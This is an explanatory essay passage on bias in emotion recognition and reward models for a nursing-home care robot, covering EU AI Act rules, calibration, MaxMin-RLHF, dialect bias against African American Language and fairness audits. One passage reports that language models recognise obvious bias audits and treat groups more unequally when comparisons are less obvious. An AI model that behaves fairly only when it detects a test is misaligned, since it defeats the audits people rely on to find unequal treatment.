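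Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (Marassi, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, Wolters Kluwer, 2025). The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It also covers recruitment and probation periods, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. On 4 February 2025, the European Commission approved draft guidelines on the Act's prohibitions. Marassi describes these guidelines as non-binding.

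Emotion recognition systems that the ban doesn't cover are "high-risk", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. High-risk systems are subject to additional duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

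A nursing home is a workplace for its nurses but not for its residents, so a robot that scored itself by the nurses' expressions would probably break the ban unless it had a medical or safety purpose. If it used the residents' expressions instead, it would be classed as high-risk. The same camera may record both groups, so the operator would have to exclude the nurses' expressions when calculating the reward. Freshfields explains the ban as a protection against discriminatory and intrusive outcomes where power is unequal. That reasoning applies at least as strongly to residents, who depend on the home for meals and medicine.

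Several kinds of reward may escape these rules:

- **Text.** The ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, because text isn't biometric data. The definition has the same limit, so it would not cover a chatbot reward like RLVER's or the errors that Dorn and colleagues found.
- **Pain and fatigue.** The guidelines treat these as physical states, not emotions. Yet people's underestimation of Black patients' pain is among the better-documented biases, and software that learns from their judgments could reproduce it.
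- **Expressions without a named emotion.** Detecting a smile isn't emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains. A robot rewarded directly for raised lip corners might therefore fall outside the definition, although it would learn much the same behaviour as one rewarded for "happiness".

Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the definition mentions intentions but the ban doesn't, whereas Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to them. The guidelines aren't binding, so a court could decide otherwise.

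### Better data and calibration

The obvious remedy is to train the software on more varied data. Only 4% of the training images that Khan and Stinson sampled showed people with the darkest skin tones. About 41% of the images were posed, and posed expressions are a poor guide to spontaneous ones.

More varied data may not help much if the labels are biased. Dorn and colleagues found that the models' labels usually matched those of people who didn't speak AAVE more closely than those of people who did. They also tested Latimer, a version of GPT fine-tuned on folk tales, oral histories and community publications. Its rate of falsely detecting anger was still 2.6 times as high for AAVE, compared with 2.8 times for GPT-4o-mini. Having members of a group label their own group's expressions seems more promising, though more data can't restore the facial movement that people lose to Parkinson's.

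Another approach is to make the software ignore the group. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) describes training on captions in which the researchers had swapped or removed the person's gender but kept the emotion label. This is reasonable when group membership should make no difference, as with the events that Kamruzzaman and colleagues used, but not when groups express the same feeling differently. For example, software that treats all faces alike will keep underestimating the feelings of the resident with Parkinson's.

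Calibration by group corrects for such differences. The designers estimate α and β for each group and reverse the error:

v = (m − α)/β

In the example of the ten spare minutes, dividing B's apparent gain of 0.10 by 0.5 restores it to 0.20, and the robot goes to her. The correction also doubles the random error in her readings, so the robot needs more of them. And it can be badly wrong for individuals. If two members of group B have sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.1, dividing their apparent gains by the average of 0.5 makes the first member's gains look 1.8 times their true size and the second's only a fifth.

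The main objection is that the home would have to record each resident's race, disability or other group membership. This information is sensitive, and a robot that has it could use it for other purposes. Lin, Chou and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities in Multi-Label Speech Emotion Recognition*, tested two ways of training speech models without recorded groups. In one, software guessed the groups, which improved fairness measures by more than 28% and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. The other used no group labels and gave a much smaller improvement of more than 4.6%, while reducing accuracy by up to 3.6%.

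Guessing also has problems, however. A resident can't correct a guess she doesn't know about, and the AI Act separately bans some systems that use biometric data to infer traits such as race. Giving the information to a language model is also risky, because the models that Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested stereotyped most when the prompt named a person's race. A safer design would apply the correction in a separate formula, after the model has produced its reading.

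In a nursing home, a better option is to calibrate the robot for each resident instead of each group, because it meets the same few people every night. It could compare its readings with each resident's own reports over several weeks. This would account for the effects of Parkinson's, missing dentures or an unusual smile without recording any of these as a category. The home would still need some group information for occasional audits of whether the calibration works equally well for everyone, but an auditor could keep that information separate from the robot.

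### Asking, or not using the signal

Self-reports could also replace the readings. A resident who says "That was too rough" gives the robot clearer information than her expression does, and she can explain what she minded. But people use rating scales differently, and a resident who depends on the robot may give polite answers, just as she may smile to be polite. Residents with advanced dementia may not be able to answer at all, so a reward based only on self-reports would leave out some of the people most at risk.

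The home could also leave emotion readings out of the robot's reward. That would remove the incentive to serve people with expressive faces first, but it would also discard what may be the only sign that a resident who can't speak is frightened. A compromise is to use the readings only to choose between ways of treating the same person. A constant offset in that person's readings cancels out in such a comparison, and reduced sensitivity doesn't change which action ranks higher. Nurses would decide how to divide the robot's time between residents, and the robot would call a nurse when a resident looked frightened.

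## Whose speech and values a reward model favours

If nurses decide how the robot divides its time, their decisions can also train a reward model. This avoids the camera's errors, but the model's scores then depend on whose judgments it learned from and how well it handles different ways of speaking.

### One model fitted to many people

Training usually adjusts a reward model's scores, r, until they predict which of two replies people choose. In the widely used Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that someone chooses reply 1 over reply 2 is

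P(1 over 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Suppose a resident tells the robot that she can't sleep, and it can offer her a joke or a short prayer. Of the judges, 90% belong to a majority group and 10% to a minority group. The prayer is chosen by 20% of the majority and 90% of the minority, so 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 27% of all judges choose it. A reward model fitted to all their choices learns to score the prayer ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0, below the joke. A model fitted to the minority alone would score the prayer about 2.2 above the joke. A robot trained on the pooled scores will tend to offer everyone the joke.

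Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that this averaging leaves a minimum error for a distinctive group. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The distance between the pooled model's parameters and those that would suit the group is at least

ε(1 − η) / (4D)

Here η is the group's share of the judgments, ε measures how far its preferences differ from everyone else's, and D limits the size of the numbers that describe a reply. The bound is largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

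Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4 to simulate users with two conflicting sets of preferences and training one reward model on different mixtures of the two. The table shows how often the reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Majority to minority | Majority (%) | Minority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| 2:1 | 72.8 | 48.8 |
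| 6:1 | 72.4 | 45.2 |
| 10:1 | 71.6 | 42.0 |

Even when the majority was only twice as large as the minority, the model did slightly worse than guessing for the minority. An ordinary accuracy test could miss this. If the test users were also mixed 10:1, overall accuracy would be 68.9%, marginally better than the 68.6% for the model trained on equal groups.

The conflict arises because the groups respond differently to the same input. If the input also includes this resident's habit of praying every night, a single reward model can score the prayer high for her and low for her neighbour. Socio-cultural information can therefore keep a minority's preferences from being averaged away.

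### African American Language

A reward model can also score a minority's speech badly even when everyone agrees on what a good reply is. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language (AAL), the name it prefers for African American Vernacular English. It used 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs a better and a worse reply to each prompt. Software translated the prompts and replies into AAL, using grammar and pronunciation rules that AAL speakers had checked.

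All 17 models became less accurate at picking the better reply. The average drop was 4 percentage points, individual drops ranged from 1 to 7, and 12 were statistically significant. For example, when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in White Mainstream English (WME), one model scored a refusal higher than a reply that revealed the number. When the user asked in AAL, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the revealing reply higher. A chatbot trained on such scores could be less safe for AAL speakers than for others.

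Mire and colleagues also compared the scores each reply received in the two dialects. Every model scored the WME version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. This result is less secure because the translations may have sounded awkward. In earlier tests of the pronunciation rules, AAL speakers gave translated texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but 3.01 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs of texts written or translated by people, mostly tweets, six models scored WME significantly higher, nine scored AAL higher and two showed no significant difference. Tweets are also an imperfect test, because they differ from chatbot replies and had no prompts.

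Even when the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models scored WME replies higher than AAL ones. Training on these scores would make a chatbot less likely to answer AAL speakers in their own dialect. Whether this harms them depends on what they want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is a clearer harm, because a resident needs the robot to understand her even if she may not want it to imitate her speech.

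One likely cause is that the preference data contain little AAL. Another possibility is that annotators who don't speak the dialect mistake it for rudeness. But some of language models' difficulties with dialect don't come from the reward model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that standard English continuations were more predictable to all six models it tested, even after a passage in African American English. When the models had to choose a continuation, however, one of them, Gemma-3, picked the African American English version 63.4% of the time.

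Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, traced the problem through several stages of training and use. Models as recent as GPT-5.5 reasoned less well about questions in AAL than about the same questions in standard English. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words found only in AAL, but tended to penalise whole passages of reasoning in the dialect. The size of the penalty varied with the task and the model. This supports the finding that reward models treat AAL differently, though they do not always score it lower.

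### Audits by group

Reward models also vary in whose opinions they score highly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven of them 493 questions from American opinion surveys, converted their scores for the possible answers into percentages, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall but ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. They best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

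The method may account for part of that result, which is surprising if one expects reward models to share the views of educated technology workers. A reward model that scores all answers about equally produces nearly equal percentages, which will match a group split across the answers better than one that mostly agrees. This could help explain why groups with more extreme political views ranked low.

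Audits of stereotypes have also had mixed results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) evaluated 27 reward models and studied five closely. On race and religion, the leading models tended to score sentences that contradicted stereotypes higher than sentences that confirmed them. On gender and occupation, they tended to do the reverse. Averaging these results could make a model look neutral. Models with higher RewardBench scores tended to be better at avoiding racial stereotypes (a correlation of 0.56) but worse at avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). A developer who chose a reward model by its general score could therefore choose one that was worse on gender.

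A more direct test changes who is asking and keeps the reply the same. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a recent reward model gave identical replies higher scores when the prompt described a white or male person. This need not affect training, because GRPO, one of the algorithms used for RLVER, compares replies to the same prompt, and raising all their scores equally changes nothing. But the reward model also scored replies higher when they had been written for that version of the prompt rather than another. This does affect the comparison, and it rewards a chatbot for adapting its answers to a person's race or sex even when neither should matter.

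Reward models for images can have similar biases. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that race and gender predicted these models' scores, and that using the scores to improve images changed which groups appeared in them.

The design of an audit can strongly affect its result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five language models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicants' names. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The models nearly always recognised obvious audits, and the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect.

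*FairFund-Bench* (2026) suggests that tests may miss unequal treatment when it is obvious what they are comparing. When 14 language models divided $10,000 among people who visibly differed only in race or gender, they nearly always gave equal shares. When the people's circumstances also differed, making the comparison less obvious, the gaps between groups were about three to four times as large, though still fairly small. A nursing home that tests its robot by swapping names in identical requests might therefore find no bias even if the robot shows some in ordinary use.

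### Whose emotions language models express

An earlier study, *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024), examined whose feelings language models express, as opposed to whose opinions. Two people can both support wearing masks, for example, while one expresses pride and the other grief. The study used the term "affective alignment" for the match between a model's emotional and moral tone and that of a group of people.

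The researchers, at the University of Southern California, had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, with 2,000 tweets per model on each topic. They compared these with millions of real tweets by American liberals and conservatives, whose politics they inferred from the news sites the users shared. Classifiers estimated the emotions and moral concerns in each tweet. For n topics, the alignment was

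S = (1/n) Σ (1 − JSDₜ)

JSDₜ, the Jensen–Shannon distance, measures how much the mix of emotions in the model's tweets on topic t differs from the mix in the group's tweets. An S of 1 means the mixes are identical.

Nearly all the models matched liberals and conservatives less well than the two groups matched each other. Every model was closer to liberals on COVID-19, but there was no significant difference on abortion. Telling the models to write as a liberal or a conservative brought 8 of 12 instruction-tuned models closer to the intended group on COVID-19, but all of them remained closer to liberals. On one topic that He and colleagues examined in detail, two models expressed much more optimism and much less anger and disgust than people did.

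These models are now old, and emotion was measured with SpanEmo, a classifier that often detects anger in AAL tweets that contain none. He et al. argue that its errors matter less because they used it on both people's and models' tweets. This holds only if SpanEmo makes similar errors on both, but people's tweets probably contain more slang and dialect.

The study also doesn't show that a closer match would be better. A chatbot rewarded for matching the emotions of political tweets would learn to be angrier. He and colleagues leave open how much affective alignment is desirable, since it depends on the use. In USC Viterbi's *Not Feeling It* (2024), He said a mismatch could matter in content moderation, for example, because a model's emotional bias might influence which posts it suppresses.

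### A penalty on the gap

One way to correct a reward model is to add a penalty to its loss for treating groups unequally. For two groups, A and B, the loss could be

L = L_all + λ |L_A − L_B|

L_all is the average loss over everyone's judgments, L_A and L_B are the averages for each group, and λ sets how much the gap counts. Suppose 90% of the judgments come from group A, and training could produce any of three models:

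| Model | L_A | L_B | L_all | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

Without a penalty, model 1 has the lowest loss. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.63, 0.455 and 0.60, so model 2 has the lowest. Compared with model 1, its loss is somewhat higher for group A and much lower for group B. With λ = 5, the totals are 1.83, 0.655 and 0.60, so the stronger penalty favours model 3, which is fairer than model 2 but worse for both groups.

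### Raising the lowest score

MaxMin-RLHF avoids this by looking at the group that does worst. It learns a separate reward function, r_u, for each group u, and looks for the policy π that achieves

max_π min_u E[r_u] − β KL(π, π_ref)

The last term keeps the chatbot from moving too far from its starting version, π_ref. In each round, training finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the chatbot to raise that reward.

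Among the ten people who voted on the robot's night round, the lowest score for the fast round, A, is 0.27, from the tenth person. The lowest score for the slower round, B, is 0.56, from each of the other nine. B therefore wins under this rule, although A won when the scores were added. B would still win if 999 people, instead of nine, each lost 0.20 from that choice, so the rule can lead to a large total loss for one person's benefit.

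Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on three pairs of simulated groups, measuring how often GPT-4 preferred the trained chatbot's replies to the original's. The method raised the minority's win rate by 10 to 15 points compared with a single reward model trained on a 10:1 mixture, but by only 2 to 8 points compared with one trained on equal numbers from both groups. The second comparison seems fairer, because the users in the data for MaxMin-RLHF were evenly divided. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller gains could be due to chance. Balancing the data may therefore be a simpler way to get much of the benefit.

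Preferences also don't fix the zero point of a reward. Adding 0.5 to all of one group's scores leaves every predicted choice the same, because the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences. But if the tenth person's scores rise by 0.5, to 0.77 for A and 1.27 for B, the lowest scores become 0.76 for A and 0.56 for B, and the robot switches to A. A designer who wants to help the worst-off group must therefore find another way to identify it.

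### Choosing the groups and the kind of fairness

The result also depends on how the designer divides people into groups. Suppose the ten people live on two floors, five on each, and the designer uses the average score of each floor. The anxious person's floor averages 0.66 for A and 0.60 for B. The other floor averages 0.76 for A and 0.56 for B. The lowest floor averages are now 0.66 for A and 0.56 for B, so A wins again. Averaging over a floor can hide the low score of its worst-off member, just as averaging over all ten people can.

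MaxMin-RLHF can group people without data on their race or religion. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. In the experiments, this sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds. But those users came from two clearly different groups, and the researchers had set the number of groups to two. Among real people, the method might separate those who like short replies from those who like long ones, leaving AAL speakers split between the two groups.

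Professional groups can matter as much as demographic ones. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while doctors focus on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling their preferences can hide this difference. Li recommends involving the affected communities in setting the norms, and cites research in which disadvantaged groups discussed different rules from those of developers. She also warns that this puts a burden on the communities and may favour those that are better organised. For example, nursing home residents with energetic families could end up setting the norms for everyone there.

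Even after choosing the groups, the designer has to choose what to make equal. Suppose 40 of 100 residents in group A need an extra night visit, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. The robot's software recognises 80% of the residents who need a visit and wrongly flags 10% of the others, in both groups. The groups therefore have equal error rates, but the results are otherwise unequal:

| | Group A | Group B |
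|---|---|---|
| Residents flagged | 32 + 6 = 38 | 16 + 8 = 24 |
| Flags that are correct | 84% | 67% |

The designer could use different thresholds so that the robot flags equal numbers from each group, or so that its flags are equally reliable, but the error rates would then differ. Software that made no mistakes would have equal error rates and equally reliable flags, but it would still flag 40 residents in one group and 20 in the other. For visits based on need, equal error rates seem the most sensible goal, because equal numbers of visits would leave some of group A without help. For something everyone wants equally, such as a friendly word at bedtime, equal numbers would make more sense.

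### Culture and place as stand-ins

Auditors need information about groups to measure any of these gaps. Mire and colleagues, for example, needed dialect labels. But putting the same information in the reward is risky. Aliman and Kester's 2019 proposal includes social and cultural information among the possible parameters of a goal function, but doesn't discuss how such parameters could lead to discrimination.

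Suppose the nursing home adds a parameter for local culture because surveys show that families in one district visit their elderly relatives almost daily. The reward then gives less credit for the robot's company in that district, on the assumption that residents already have plenty. If most people there belong to one immigrant community, the parameter is a proxy for their origin. A resident whose children have moved abroad would get less company because of what her neighbours' families do. The number of visits she received last week would be a better parameter, and the robot wouldn't need to know where she comes from.

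Leaving out race and district may not be enough, because speech can reveal a person's background. In Elle's 2026 study, a simple classifier could tell with at least 99% accuracy, from the internal states of nine language models, whether a question was in AAL or standard English. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested how ten models described speakers of four dialects in housing decisions, such as choosing a roommate. The bias was only modestly larger than the differences produced by trivial facts, such as liking red or blue. But it was largest for a non-standard dialect and smallest for a more prestigious one whose speakers had the same nationality and race. A dialect can therefore be a proxy for social status as well as race, and an audit that compares only races would miss bias based on status.

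A useful test is whether the parameter still matters once the robot knows the resident's circumstances and wishes. If she has asked it to wake her for the meal before a fast, her religion explains the request but doesn't need its own term in the reward. If she can't tell the robot what she wants, cultural information may be the best available guess, and the home should treat it as a guess that she or her family can correct.

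### The case for leaving affect out

Another response is to exclude feelings and culture from the objective and apply the same rules to everyone. Two residents with the same prescription would then get the same number of visits, even if one cries more easily or has a face that is easier to read on camera. This approach treats like cases alike, and the argument for it is strongest where a decision distributes burdens or punishments. Two defendants who committed the same offence shouldn't receive different sentences because one weeps more convincingly. He and colleagues likewise warn that an overly empathetic language model could damage impartiality in court.

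Schenk (2025), in *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, tested how people weigh two ideals, mechanical objectivity and empathic understanding. Mechanical objectivity means applying rules impersonally, so that similar cases get similar results. Empathic understanding is the capacity to share another person's feelings and motives. In a survey experiment, 793 students in Switzerland judged whether it was permissible for AI to decide criminal cases. Both ideals affected their judgments. Empathy mattered more to students with a strong social orientation, meaning a need for contact and solidarity with others, and AI's lack of empathy made them especially sceptical of AI judges.

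The experiment shows that people care about both ideals, but it does not show which one leads to fairer decisions. The participants were students in a country where trust in the courts is high, so defendants or nursing home residents might answer differently.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee fairness. Schenk notes that an algorithm can apply its rules perfectly and still discriminate against people of colour. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested had no separate term for affect, yet they were less accurate on African American Language (AAL). Leaving affect out would remove one source of unequal treatment, but it would not correct this gap in accuracy.

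Rules that ignore feelings can also miss relevant facts. If one resident refuses a tablet because she dislikes the taste and another refuses it because she is terrified of choking, treating them identically would be consistent but careless. The home could instead apply a consistent rule that considers feelings, such as having the robot stop and call a nurse whenever a resident says she is afraid. This would protect all residents equally, provided the robot can recognise those words in each resident's dialect.
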